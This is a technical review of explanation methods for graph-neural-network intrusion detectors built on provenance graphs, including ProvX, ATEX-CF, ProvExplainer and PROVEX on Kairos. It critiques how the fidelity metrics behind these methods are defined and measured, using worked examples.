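They do not specify whether the mask times cover one alert or a whole test set. This matters for a company with 17,000 alerts a week, since even 733 seconds per alert would add up to 144 days of computing. A whole test set is more plausible. The rates they report for OpTC imply roughly 190 to 270 explained alerts, depending on the detector, so each alert would take about 4 seconds with any of the three detectors. A week's alerts would then take about 19 hours, close to the lower estimate for GNNExplainer.

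ProvX needs a differentiable detector because it adjusts the mask using the gradient of the attack probability. It can't explain a commercial product that returns only alarms or a detector whose final stage is a set of hard rules.

Gradients can also be too weak to use. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar mask-based method, CF-GNNExplainer, failed on GAT and on a graph transformer. These networks divide a fixed amount of attention among a node's neighbours. With N similar neighbours, an edge's share changes only about 1/N as fast as its input to the attention calculation, so the gradient nearly vanishes at hubs. This may not be the full explanation, since a GCN that averages over N neighbours also divides each one's influence by about N, and ProvX reversed more predictions on GAT than on the GCN. How the software applies the mask inside the attention layer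 probably matters as much as the type of network.

### Adding edges as well as removing them

ProvX only weakens existing edges, but some predictions depend on missing edges. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Removing edges cannot reverse that decision, but adding one connection would.

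Their method, ATEX-CF, therefore considers additions too. A graph has too many possible new edges to try them all, so ATEX-CF takes candidates from GOttack, an algorithm for fooling GNNs. Each candidate edge has a value between −1 and 1, which the method rounds to −1 (remove), 0 (leave alone) or 1 (add) so that the detector never receives fractional edges. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the method computes gradients as if it had not rounded.

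Two other features address weaknesses of ProvX. The flip loss becomes zero as soon as the label changes, so pushing the probability lower doesn't reduce the loss further. A final pruning step then tries undoing each change, starting with the least important, and discards the change if the prediction stays reversed. On the web-server alert, pruning would remove the benign edge e4 and keep only e1, but this would leave the analyst with a third of the attack.

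Zhang and colleagues tested ATEX-CF on node labels, mostly in citation networks and artificial graphs, with a limit of five changes. On the Cora citation network, it reversed 72% of a GCN's predictions, with an average of 1.63 changes per success. CF-GNNExplainer, which only removes edges, reversed 49%. Removing edges in the order of GNNExplainer's ranking reversed 22%, which suggests that the edges that support a prediction are often not the ones whose removal would change it. On an artificial graph with planted house shapes, however, removing edges by PGExplainer's ranking reversed 73% of predictions, more than CF-GNNExplainer's 64%.

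ATEX-CF took 7.26 seconds per node on Cora, compared with 0.44 for GNNExplainer. Much of its advantage in reversing predictions came from adding edges. When Zhang and colleagues penalized additions too heavily for the method to use them, the share of reversed predictions fell from 70% to 42%, below CF-GNNExplainer's result.

Added edges are hard to justify in a provenance graph because they represent events that never happened. ATEX-CF discourages large changes in a node's number of connections and in how densely its neighbours are linked, but it has no rules about the timing or meaning of events, so it could propose that a process read a file before the file existed. Even an addition that is possible may not help an analyst understand the break-in. For example, if a detector averages over all nodes, reading several hundred ordinary files might cancel an alarm, which is mainly useful to an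 attacker who wants to hide. Additions make more sense when an alarm depends on something missing, such as when a program never loads its usual libraries.

### ProvExplainer: imitating the detector with a decision tree

ProvExplainer, which Mukherjee and colleagues introduced in 2023 and last revised in 2025, explains a detector by training a decision tree to predict the detector's output, rather than by altering the alert graph. A decision tree is a sequence of threshold tests that a person can read. It cannot take a graph as input, so ProvExplainer first describes each graph with two groups of features.

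The first group consists of small subgraph patterns. A mining program called GERM collects patterns of limited size from the attack graphs in the training data. One pattern from a DARPA phishing attack shows a malicious process writing a file that several of its copies then read. ProvExplainer scores each pattern separately on the attack graphs and the benign graphs:

score = 0.2 · diversity + 0.4 · coverage + 0.1 · size + 0.3 · support

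Diversity is the variety of node and edge types in the pattern, coverage is the share of graphs that contain it, size is its average number of nodes, and support is how often it occurs within a graph. ProvExplainer keeps the patterns with the largest absolute difference between the two scores.

Diversity does not affect that choice, because a pattern has the same diversity in both groups and the term cancels. Support can affect it too much unless the counts are rescaled. If a pattern occurs once in every attack graph and once in 1% of benign graphs, coverage and support together contribute 0.69 to the difference. A routine library read that occurs 50 times in every attack graph and 40 times in every benign one contributes 3, although it is in every graph of both kinds.

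The second group has six standard measures of graph structure:

- **Degree centrality:** the number of edges at a node.
- **Closeness centrality:** the inverse of a node's average distance from the others.
- **Betweenness centrality:** how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes.
- **Eigenvector centrality:** a score that is high for nodes connected to other high-scoring nodes.
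- **Clustering triangles:** the number of triangles that include the node.
- **Clustering coefficient:** how densely the node's neighbours are connected to each other.

When a program writes a copy of itself and launches a child process that reads the copy, the three form a triangle in the graph. Ransomware that encrypts thousands of files creates a hub with many spokes and few triangles. But ordinary programs create triangles too, for instance when a Windows service launches a helper and both read the same library.

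Mukherjee and colleagues ignore names, paths and numerical attributes, arguing that attackers can change a filename more easily than the structure of their activity. In the web-server alert, this discards useful information. Nginx and bash are each connected to the other and to two further nodes, so all six measures are identical for the server and the attacker's shell. A pattern can show that bash read a file and contacted a network address, but not that the file was /etc/passwd, so a harmless backup script would match it too.

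ProvExplainer trains the tree on each graph's features and the detector's prediction rather than the true label, and gives more weight to graphs that the tree gets wrong. For a new alert, it follows the graph's path through the tree and returns the nodes that belong to the patterns tested along that path, starting with those tested nearest the root. This order makes the ranking less specific to each alert, because every graph starts at the same root.

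### How closely the tree follows the detector

Mukherjee and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted F1 score, on which 1 means that the tree and the detector give every graph the same label:

| Dataset | Agreement with GAT | Agreement with GraphSAGE | Attack graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA FiveDirections | 0.88 | 0.85 | 13 |
| DARPA TRACE | 0.93 | 0.87 | 8 |
| DARPA THEIA | 1.00 | 0.94 | 9 |
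| Enterprise APT | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1,836 |
| Supply-chain APT | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1,092 |
| Fileless malware (average) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1,043 |

The fileless malware impersonates standard programs such as svchost.exe, but its structure differs clearly from theirs. The figures for FiveDirections are lower partly because of attacks that work through memory, which these provenance graphs do not record.

The DARPA figures are weak evidence because there are so few attack graphs. TRACE has only 8, compared with 1,883 benign graphs. If the test data had the same proportions and the detector were always right, a tree that called every graph benign would score about 0.99 while missing every attack. The Enterprise and supply-chain results are much stronger evidence. The detectors' F1 scores there were only 0.80 to 0.82, so the tree must have reproduced many of their mistakes, as a faithful substitute should.

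The tree can agree with the detector on every label and still rely on different features. Suppose the graphs the detector flags, and no others, happen to contain a process with more than 100 connections. A tree that tests only for such a process would match the detector on every graph, even if the detector relied on something else, such as web servers launching shells. ProvExplainer infers its explanation from a correlation across many graphs, whereas ProvX at least runs the detector on altered versions of the alert being explained.

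Some alerts get no node-level explanation. This happens when the tree and the detector disagree, because the tree's path then explains a different decision from the detector's. It also happens when the path contains only whole-graph measures, such as a high average clustering coefficient, because there are then no pattern nodes to show. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that these measures can still indicate a long-running attack, but the measures don't show an analyst where to start investigating.

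ProvExplainer also has difficulty with unfamiliar attacks, because it can explain a detection only with patterns that GERM found in the training data. Those patterns must also be small enough to search for in a new graph. When the distinctive structures of fileless malware appeared only in the test data, ProvExplainer's explanations became less complete. Mukherjee and colleagues accept this limit and present the system as a way to validate detections of known kinds of attack.

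### Replacing a factual explainer

ProvX's main strength is that an analyst can check its answer by deleting the returned edges and running the detector again to see whether they were decisive. A short counterfactual can also direct the analyst to a turning point, such as the launch of a shell, instead of a large area of suspicious activity. Wu and colleagues also describe a use that factual explainers lack. When an attacker has hidden an intrusion among benign events, ProvX can search for the edges whose removal would bring the alarm back, and these may show how the intrusion was hidden.

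The argument against ProvX is that investigating an intrusion requires more than the few edges that change the detector's verdict. Attackers often repeat themselves, and the better a counterfactual method is at finding the smallest change, the more of this redundant activity it leaves out. ProvX also has several of GNNExplainer's limits, including fractional edges, random starting weights and the need for gradients. For an analyst who already uses GNNExplainer, ProvX is more useful as a second check than as a replacement. A factual explanation can supply the sequence of events, and a counterfactual search can then test which of them the alarm depends on. If the two lists have little in common, the evidence probably contains substitutes like e2 and e3.

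ProvExplainer is better suited to closed detectors because it needs only their outputs. Its patterns can correspond to techniques an analyst recognises, such as malware copying itself. It can also return several patterns from different parts of a graph, whereas SubgraphX must return a connected subgraph. Mukherjee and colleagues say that ProvExplainer requires no access to the detector's training data, but someone must still supply benign and attack graphs to mine for patterns and train the tree. A company with a good archive of past intrusions could use it to recognise familiar techniques quickly. For a new kind of attack, a method that examines the alert itself is safer, because the tree may have no pattern for the events that matter.

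## Explaining detectors that score surprise

Most provenance detectors score events by how badly a model of normal behaviour predicted them. They do not output the probability of "attack" that ProvX and most of the other explainers were designed to explain. Kairos, the event-level detector of Cheng and colleagues, is one of these detectors, and PROVEX is an explanation pipeline built on top of it.

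### How Kairos scores events and raises alerts

Kairos keeps a memory for each process, file and socket node, stored as a vector of 100 numbers that are all zero when the node first appears. After each event, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network for processing sequences, updates the memories of the two nodes involved, using their old memories and the event. A web server's memory can therefore reflect events from days ago.

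To score a new event, Kairos predicts its type from the two nodes' memories, a sample of up to 20 neighbours, and the types and times of the events that connect them. It gives each of the nine event types a probability, and the anomaly score is the prediction error:

error = −ln P(observed type)

If nginx executes bash and Kairos gave "execute" a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11; at a probability of 0.005, it is 5.30. Kairos adds the event to the memories only after scoring it, so the event can't affect its own score.

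Many surprising events are harmless, so Kairos combines them before raising an alert:

1. In each 15-minute window, it selects the events whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean.
2. It marks a node as suspicious if the node takes part in such an event and is also rare. Rarity is ln(N/(N_v + 1)), where N is the number of windows and N_v the number that contain the node.
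3. It links windows that share a suspicious node into a queue.
4. It scores each window by the mean of its high errors and multiplies the window scores to get the queue's score.
5. It raises an alert if the queue's score exceeds a threshold chosen on benign data.

Finally, Kairos groups the high-error events into densely connected communities and draws a summary graph. On the CADETS recording from E3, it flagged five windows, four of which contained attack activity, and reduced 115,712 edges to a summary of 26. The summary shows which events were surprising and how they connect, but an explainer is still needed to identify the earlier activity that made them surprising.

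### What the explanation should preserve

GNNExplainer needs a label to preserve. In PyTorch Geometric, this can be the model's own output (a "model" explanation) or the true label (a "phenomenon" explanation). The two labels are the same when the classifier is right, but they differ for any event with a high enough error. If an event's error is above 5.016, the threshold reported for PROVEX, the model gives its true type a probability below 0.0066. The most likely of the nine event types must have a probability of at least 0.11, so the model's prediction for such an event is always wrong.

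Preserving the predicted type or its probability does not preserve the alarm. Suppose Kairos predicts "read" with a probability of 0.90 when nginx executes bash. A mask could keep that probability at 0.90 while raising the probability of "execute" from 0.005 to 0.05. The predicted type would stay the same, but the error would fall from 5.30 to 3.00, well below the threshold.

Preserving the observed type is worse, as a made-up example shows. Nginx has been sending pages to visitors, which makes a shell launch unlikely, but it once executed a maintenance script, which makes a shell launch more plausible.

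| Context kept | Probability of "execute" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Only the page serving | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| Only the maintenance script | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A mask trained to raise the probability of the observed type keeps the maintenance script because that context makes the event look most normal and so gives the lowest error. A mask trained to hold the error constant keeps the page-serving activity, which is why the event set off the detector. The script could still interest an analyst who suspects a false alarm, but only if it is labeled accurately, for example as "evidence that this is normal".

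Holding the error constant is the best of the three targets, but it needs a baseline. If an event type were so rare that its error was 5.30 even without context, an empty explanation would preserve the error perfectly. Reporting the error without context, which is 3.00 in the running example, would show how much of the surprise the context accounts for.

Some detectors have no predicted or observed class, so an explainer can only work with the error. For example, Theseus, the reference model in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), scores a process by the squared distance between a vector describing it and the model's reconstruction of that vector.

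### GraphMask

One of the three explainers in PROVEX is an adaptation of GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed for language tasks. For every edge in every layer, GraphMask decides whether the GNN needs the message m that travels along it. It replaces an unneeded message with a learned constant b:

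new message = z·m + (1 − z)·b

The gate z is close to 0 or 1. The method replaces the message instead of deleting it because a GNN can become unstable when a node has far fewer neighbours than in training. It looks for the fewest edges that keep the output within a set tolerance of the original. Like PGExplainer, it trains one small network on many examples and then applies it to new ones.

This shared training helps GraphMask find complete explanations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested it on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges, where a GNN had to decide whether one colour outnumbered another. The GNN must count both colours, so a correct explanation contains every edge of either colour. GraphMask found all of these edges, while a version fitted to each graph separately found 26.2% and GNNExplainer found 16.8%. A single edge of the more common colour is enough to reproduce the right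 answer, so methods that fit one graph at a time discard the rest. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

### The PROVEX pipeline

*PROVEX*, by Devang Dhanuka and Nidhi Rastogi, takes a Kairos alert and processes each of its windows as follows:

1. Rank the events by error and keep the top 25.
2. Run GraphMask on each of these events for 200 rounds and combine the results into a ranking of edges for the window.
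3. Add up the errors of each node's events and keep at most 20 nodes.
4. For the events of each of these nodes, run GNNExplainer and VA-TGExplainer.
5. Write the edge scores to a report and draw the highlighted graph.

VA-TGExplainer is variational, meaning it learns a distribution over masks instead of a single mask. Each edge has a mean μ and a spread σ, and each random draw gives it the weight sigmoid(μ + σ·ε), where ε is standard normal noise. Dhanuka and Rastogi wanted it to give two interchangeable edges medium scores instead of picking one arbitrarily. However, the noise on each edge is independent, so the method cannot express "one or the other", and an analyst cannot tell two substitutes from two weak influences. The spread could help show how firm a score is, but PROVEX does not yet export it.

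The limits leave out most of the surprising events. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had errors above 5.016, but 25 events in each of five windows make only 125, or about 1% of those 10,833. Cheng and colleagues count only 1,248 attack edges in the whole CADETS recording, so if both papers count events in the same way, at least 88% of the high-error events were benign. Before any explainer runs, the ranking by error has therefore already determined much of what an analyst will see.

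The limits exist because the explainers take a long time to run. GraphMask takes 1 to 2 seconds per event, GNNExplainer 2 to 3, and VA-TGExplainer 3 to 5. Running all three on 125 events, one event at a time, would take about 12 to 21 minutes. Running them on all 10,833 events would take 18 to 30 hours.

### Explainers with opposite objectives

The three explainers in PROVEX do not share a target:

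| Explainer | What it tries to do | Context it favours |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMask | keep the error the same | what made the event surprising |
| GNNExplainer | raise the probability of the observed type | what makes the event look normal |
| VA-TGExplainer | the same, averaged over random masks | what makes the event look normal |

GNNExplainer's usual loss is −log P(y | masked graph). Dhanuka and Rastogi set y to the true event type, which makes the loss equal to Kairos's anomaly score. GNNExplainer then searches for the mask that lowers the score the most, as in the maintenance-script example. VA-TGExplainer minimises the same quantity plus two penalties, neither of which concerns the order of events. A simple fix for both would be to use the difference between the masked and original errors, as the adapted GraphMask does.

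PROVEX treats agreement among its explainers as a reason for confidence. In a sample report, GraphMask gives the edge for nginx launching bash a weight of 0.92, and GNNExplainer gives it 0.99. Because one method preserves the surprise and the other reduces it, their agreement does not confirm that the edge caused the alarm. The adapted GraphMask also fits each event separately, which exposes it to hindsight bias.

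In another example from the paper, GNNExplainer explains why bash's read of /etc/passwd was anomalous by highlighting that same read. Kairos doesn't use an event as input when predicting it, so the highlighted edge could only be an earlier read of the same file.

### Fidelity scores and edge removal

Dhanuka and Rastogi report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 for GNNExplainer. They define comprehensiveness as the fall in the model's probability when the explanation is removed. This cannot be the probability of the observed type for the events behind the alarm, because that probability is below 0.0066 and cannot fall by 0.82. The average could be that high only if Kairos predicted most of the explained events well. Elsewhere the paper describes comprehensiveness as the fall in the anomaly score, so that 0.9 means a 90% reduction. On that reading, removing the explanation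 would reduce an error of 5.30 to 0.95.

Sufficiency has two conflicting definitions. In the description of the method, it measures how much of the anomaly signal remains when the detector receives only the explanation, so higher is better, and the sample report shows 0.81. In the experiments, it is the original probability minus the probability with only the explanation, so lower is better. A score of 0.15 is good under the second definition, but under the first it would mean that the explanation alone reproduces little of the alarm, as one would expect from a mask trained to lower the error. The two scores are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

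The edge-removal test is easier to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi deleted edges from the input one at a time and ran the detector again:

| Removed edge | Does the alert remain? | Fall in anomaly score | GraphMask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nginx to bash | no | 78% | 0.85 |
| From bash to /tmp/lib.so | no | 52% | 0.79 |
| From bash to the outside address 78.205.235.65 | no | 41% | 0.72 |
| From sshd to log | yes | 3% | 0.12 |
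| From cron to tmp | yes | 1% | 0.08 |

GraphMask's ranking matches the size of the effects, and the three influential edges belong to the attack. Both results support GraphMask, the explainer with the right target. But GraphMask had already rated the comparison edges unimportant. Removing other high-error edges, or edges chosen at random, would be a harder test.

The size of the effects is also puzzling. With 10,833 high-error events in five windows, each window averages about 2,200, and Kairos scores the window by their mean error. Deleting one event barely changes that mean, even if the event's error is very high. For the score to fall by 78%, the deletion would have to change the errors of a great many other events. The percentages more likely refer to a different score, which the paper does not define.

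These results all come from one attack on one host, from 11:00 to 12:15 on 6 April 2018. The study did not measure whether explanations stay the same across random seeds. PROVEX also explains false alarms faithfully, but a faithful explanation does not necessarily reveal that an alarm is false.

### Event order and memory

Kairos uses the order of events, but GNNExplainer and other static explainers ignore it. Li, Wang and Yan (2025) point out in *GRExplainer* that repeated events can differ in meaning and importance depending on when they happen.

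Several explainers work with event sequences directly. T-GNNExplainer (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a separately trained network, to look for the earlier events that led to a prediction. *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* later reproduced the main T-GNNExplainer findings. *TempME* (2023) scores small time-ordered patterns of events instead of single events, which makes disconnected explanations less likely.

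*Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) looks for counterfactual sets of past events, whose removal would change the model's prediction. Its tree-search method, CoDy, needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and its success rate was up to 59% higher than those of a greedy search and T-GNNExplainer. For Kairos, such a search would give a more informative answer if it had to lower an event's error to the window's average rather than just below the threshold of 5.016. An event with an error of 5.30 drops below that threshold once the probability of its type rises from 0.005 to just over 0.0066, and many irrelevant deletions could cause so small a change.

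These methods also save time in ways that make them poorly suited to slow intrusions. CoDy searches only nearby and recent events. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* presents TemGX, which includes decay over time in its measure of influence. T-GNNExplainer missed the start of the slow attack in the Trace2Vec case study for a similar reason.

Memory is a further obstacle because an old event can still affect the prediction through a node's memory when it is no longer among the sampled neighbours. PROVEX stores the memories along with each event's neighbourhood but masks only the neighbouring edges, so it cannot attribute a prediction to an event that affects it only through memory. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, find the same limitation in T-GNNExplainer and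 TempME.

In a later DARPA exercise, an attacker broke into the CADETS machine through nginx and moved on, while nginx went back to serving ordinary requests. Kairos kept assigning high errors to nginx's events because the break-in was still in its memory. It flagged nine windows that were labelled benign, but Cheng and colleagues argue that all nine flags were justified because nginx remained compromised. An explainer that masks only nginx's neighbouring edges could highlight harmless requests instead of the earlier break-in that caused the high errors.

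Xiong and colleagues extend GNN-LRP's relevance propagation back through the memory updates. In simulated epidemics and social networks, where they knew which events mattered, their method identified those events better than T-GNNExplainer did. The method has the right structure for Kairos, but they did not test it on intrusion data.

Even a correctly ordered explanation depends on accurate clocks. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) found no stated limit on clock error in current provenance detectors. If two machines' clocks can each be wrong by up to two seconds, we can tell which event came first only when the timestamps differ by more than four seconds. On a single machine, delayed tasks can also make an effect occur long after its cause.

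### From one event to the whole alert

PROVEX explains single events and then aggregates the results, but a Kairos alert also depends on rare nodes, links between windows and the multiplication of window scores. If five linked windows each score 6, their queue scores 6⁵ = 7,776. A queue of two windows with much more surprising events, scoring 20 each, reaches only 20² = 400. When every window scores well above 1, the number of linked windows can matter more than how surprising any event was.

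A link between two windows may therefore cause an alert. A rare file such as /tmp/lib.so that appears in both windows can join them into one queue and push the score over the threshold. No mask over the context of a single event would reveal this, because the link does not affect that event's error.

PROVEX also describes the queue's score as a sum, although Kairos uses a product, which changes how important a window appears. If the score of one of the five windows drops by 78%, from 6 to 1.32, the product also falls by 78%, but the sum falls by only 16%.

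This part of the alert needs no learned explainer because its rules are simple arithmetic. Software could list the nodes that linked the windows and recalculate the queue's score with each one removed in turn. To test an event's full effect, the software would have to delete the event, replay everything that followed so that the memories change too, and rebuild the windows and queues. That is slow for thousands of events but feasible for the few that an explanation ranks highest.

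## Faithfulness to the detector and how it is measured

An explanation is faithful if the events it contains are the ones that produced the detector's output. The usual metrics are fidelity+ and fidelity−, which measure how much the output changes when the detector is rerun on an edited alert graph. In their basic form, neither needs attack labels, so both work on any alert, true or false.

### Removing the explanation or keeping only it

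Let G be an alert graph, S its explanation and p the detector's probability of attack. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the probability version of the measures, which amounts to:

fidelity+ = mean{ p(G) − p(G without S) }

fidelity− = mean{ p(G) − p(S alone) }

The two measures are graded forms of necessity and sufficiency, averaged over all test alerts. A high fidelity+ means that the detector's confidence depended on the events in S. A fidelity− close to zero means that those events are enough by themselves to produce that confidence.

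The label version counts changed decisions instead. Fidelity+ is the share of alarms that disappear when S is removed, and fidelity− is the share that disappear when only S remains. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls the first share the probability of necessity, and its probability of sufficiency is 1 minus the second. The label version is easier to interpret, but it scores a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 as 0 and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as 1.

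On the web-server alert, whose full graph has an attack probability of 0.953, the measures come out as follows:

| Explanation | Attack edges | Fidelity+ (probability) | Fidelity− (probability) | Fidelity+ (label) | Fidelity− (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e2, e3 (the whole attack) | 3 of 3 | 0.684 | 0.072 | 1 | 0 |
| e1, e2, e4 | 2 of 3 | 0.833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e1, e2 | 2 of 2 | 0.684 | 0.072 | 1 | 0 |
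| e1, e4 | 1 of 2 | 0.833 | 0.684 | 1 | 1 |
| All five edges | 3 of 5 | 0.833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The set of e1, e2 and e4 scores better than the true attack on both probability measures, even though it includes the harmless log entry (e4) and omits the outgoing connection (e3). Removing the true attack leaves the log entry in place, which keeps the probability at 0.269, while removing e1, e2 and e4 lowers it to 0.119.

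The measurement is correct, because the detector does use the log entry. Faithfulness and attack recovery are different properties, and here the more faithful explanation recovers less of the attack. A better explainer would only find e1, e2 and e4 more reliably.

The label version gives both sets the same score. Finding the outgoing connection doesn't raise the score in either version, since e1 and e2 alone score the same as the whole attack.

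As the last row of the table shows, returning the entire graph gives the best possible scores. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) describes this limitation as inherent. Fidelity scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same size.

Fidelity scores also depend on the detector's confidence, because the sigmoid saturates. If other evidence raised the web-server score from 3 to 10, fidelity+ for the true attack would drop from 0.684 to 0.002. An average over many alerts can therefore reflect the detector's confidence more than the quality of the explainer.

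An explanation can also score better by leaving out benign events that count against the alarm, as with the fidelity score in the Trace2Vec study. Fidelity− then becomes negative, and because lower values are treated as better, the explanation ranks above one that reproduces the detector's output exactly.

### One name for several measures

Papers differ in which label they check predictions against. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) uses the true label from the dataset instead of the detector's own prediction. With true labels, each graph contributes 1 if the original prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the same score for the prediction after the explanation is removed. If removing an explanation cancels a false alarm, the graph therefore contributes −1, even though the explanation identified what caused the alarm.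 For the error-prone OpTC GCN of Wu and colleagues, if removing the explanations cancelled every alarm, fidelity+ would be 1 with predicted labels and about 0.15 with true ones.

Papers do not use the names fidelity+ and fidelity− consistently. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes its fidelity+ as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, which most papers call fidelity−.

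Other papers combine fidelity+ and fidelity− into one score. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) subtracts fidelity− from fidelity+ and averages the result over several explanation sizes. The characterisation score in the 2022 survey is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 minus fidelity−. On the web-server alert, the set with the log entry still scores higher than the true attack on both measures, with a difference of 0.83 against 0.61 and a characterisation score of 0.91 against 0.79.

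When Mukherjee and colleagues evaluated ProvExplainer, they changed how fidelity− is measured. They remove k randomly chosen nodes that the explainer considered unimportant, where k is the size of the explanation, and check whether the prediction stays the same. This is a much gentler test than the usual one, which removes everything outside the explanation. For a 40-node explanation of an average-sized DARPA attack graph, the usual method would delete the other 737 nodes, while theirs deletes 40. If the explainer had missed 20 attack nodes, the random deletion would remove about one of them on average.

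In the web-server alert, the two procedures give opposite scores to an explanation consisting only of the shell launch (e1). This edge can't raise the alarm by itself, so the explanation gets the worst possible score under the usual label version of fidelity−. But removing any one of the other four edges leaves the alarm on, so it gets a perfect score under the random-removal rule.

The rule is still useful as a control for fidelity+, because it measures how often removing k arbitrary nodes changes the prediction. If removing the explanation changes many predictions and removing the same number of other nodes changes few, the explainer has found nodes that matter more than most.

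When explaining a GAT detector on the Enterprise and supply-chain attacks, ProvExplainer ranked first on both fidelity+ and fidelity−. SubgraphX came close on fidelity+, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer trailed, and GNNExplainer had the worst fidelity−. On fileless malware, ProvExplainer was middling for short explanations but ranked first on fidelity+ for longer ones, with SubgraphX second. Unfamiliar attack structures in the test data hurt ProvExplainer's fidelity− on fileless malware, though the other explainers' scores worsened faster as k increased. Some worsening is expected because removing more random nodes changes the graph more.

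Overall, Mukherjee and colleagues report that ProvExplainer's fidelity+ is up to 29% higher and its fidelity− 12% lower than those of the other explainers. They also report an advantage on the DARPA recordings, but TRACE has so few attack graphs that a single changed prediction moves the label version of these metrics by 12.5 percentage points.

### The mitigation efficacy rate

Wu and colleagues evaluate ProvX with a measure they call the mitigation efficacy rate. It's the label version of fidelity+ with an extra intervention. They remove the K edges that the explainer returned, blank the features of the nodes at both ends of each edge, and count the share of alarms that go off:

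| Detector | OpTC (K = 10) | CADETS (K = 30) | THEIA (K = 30) | TRACE (K = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.186 | 0.394 | 0.320 | 0.352 |
| GAT | 0.593 | 0.453 | 0.436 | 0.468 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.770 | 0.488 | 0.456 | 0.575 |

The twelve rates average 0.457, so on average more than half of the alarms remain. The rate rises with the budget, K. On OpTC with GraphSAGE, increasing K from 10 to 20 raised it from 0.770 to 0.819. Wu and colleagues warn against reading much into results at large K, because removing a big part of a graph will obviously change the prediction.

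The study compared ProvX with six other explainers under the same procedure, and ProvX scored highest on all three detectors, so the choice of edges must matter. But ProvX is also the only one of the seven that optimises for changing the prediction, and the study has no control that removes random edges, so it is unclear how much of the rate comes from choosing the right edges.

Such a control could produce surprisingly high rates. Suppose the web-server detector recognises the shell launch only if the features of both nginx and bash are intact. All five edges in the alert have nginx or bash at one end, so removing a random edge and blanking its endpoints would always cancel the alarm, even if the edge were the irrelevant page read (e5). Without the blanking, only one of the five possible removals, that of e1, would cancel it.

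In larger alerts, blanking a hub could have the same effect. If a fifth of the edges in a large graph touch one busy server, a random list of ten edges includes at least one of them about 89% of the time, and a random list of 20 does 99% of the time. The rate could then look high and rise with K regardless of which edges the explainer picks.

The GCN results suggest that blanking does not always have such a strong effect, since fewer than a fifth of the model's OpTC alarms disappeared. The doubt is greater for GraphSAGE, where the rate is four times as high. A fair control would use K random edges whose endpoints have about as many connections as those in ProvX's list, and would include results with and without blanking.

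Explainers have compared poorly with random baselines before, as in the vulnerability tests by Ganz and colleagues. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) examined networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Their faithfulness varied widely between datasets, and comparison with a completely uninformed baseline further weakened the claim that they are faithful by design.

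### Graphs the detector has never seen

The main objection to all these measures is that they run the detector on graphs unlike any in its training data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of molecules that cause mutations. The chemical group responsible has only two bonds, so to compute fidelity−, the network must classify a two-edge fragment that could never be a molecule in the dataset. A misclassification might mean that the explanation is poor, or only that the network behaves erratically on fragments.

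This problem is worse on provenance graphs because a detector trained on subgraphs with hundreds of nodes can't be expected to behave sensibly on ten edges. Fidelity+ is less extreme because it leaves most of the graph in place, but like ProvX's deletions, it can still produce histories that could not have happened.

Zheng and colleagues propose fidelity measures that remove fewer edges. Their robust fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. Their robust fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each edge outside it with probability α₂. They average over many random draws, with α₁ at 0.1 and α₂ at 0.9, so both tests keep most of the graph. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original measures.

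To test the repair, they used datasets in which a known pattern determines the label. They damaged the correct explanation by deleting some of its edges and adding others, then checked whether each measure got worse as the damage increased. A perfect fidelity+ would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of damage. For a GCN, the original measure's correlations on the four datasets were 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19, while the robust version's were all −0.99 or −1. With another network, GIN, the robust version also reached −1 on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, all the fidelity measures, old and new, improved as the explanations got worse.

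This is good evidence that ordinary fidelity can mislead. However, the test assumes that the network relies on the known pattern, so a measure passes by agreeing with the correct answer to the task. If a detector relies on something else, a faithfulness measure should disagree with that answer. This happens on the web-server alert, where the set with the log entry still scores better than the true attack on the robust measures, with 0.076 against 0.075 on fidelity+ and 0 against 0.007 on fidelity−, where lower is better.

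Small edits can also understate the importance of redundant evidence. Ordinary fidelity+ is 0.684 for the two attack edges, the file read and the outgoing connection (e2 and e3), because removing both cancels the alarm. It is 0.072 for the two benign edges, the log entry and the page read (e4 and e5). With α₁ at 0.1, however, both attack edges disappear together in only 1% of draws, and their robust fidelity+ falls to 0.0068, below the 0.0072 for the benign edges. The same could happen in real alerts with repeated attack events. A larger α₁ would reduce the problem but bring back the unfamiliar graphs.

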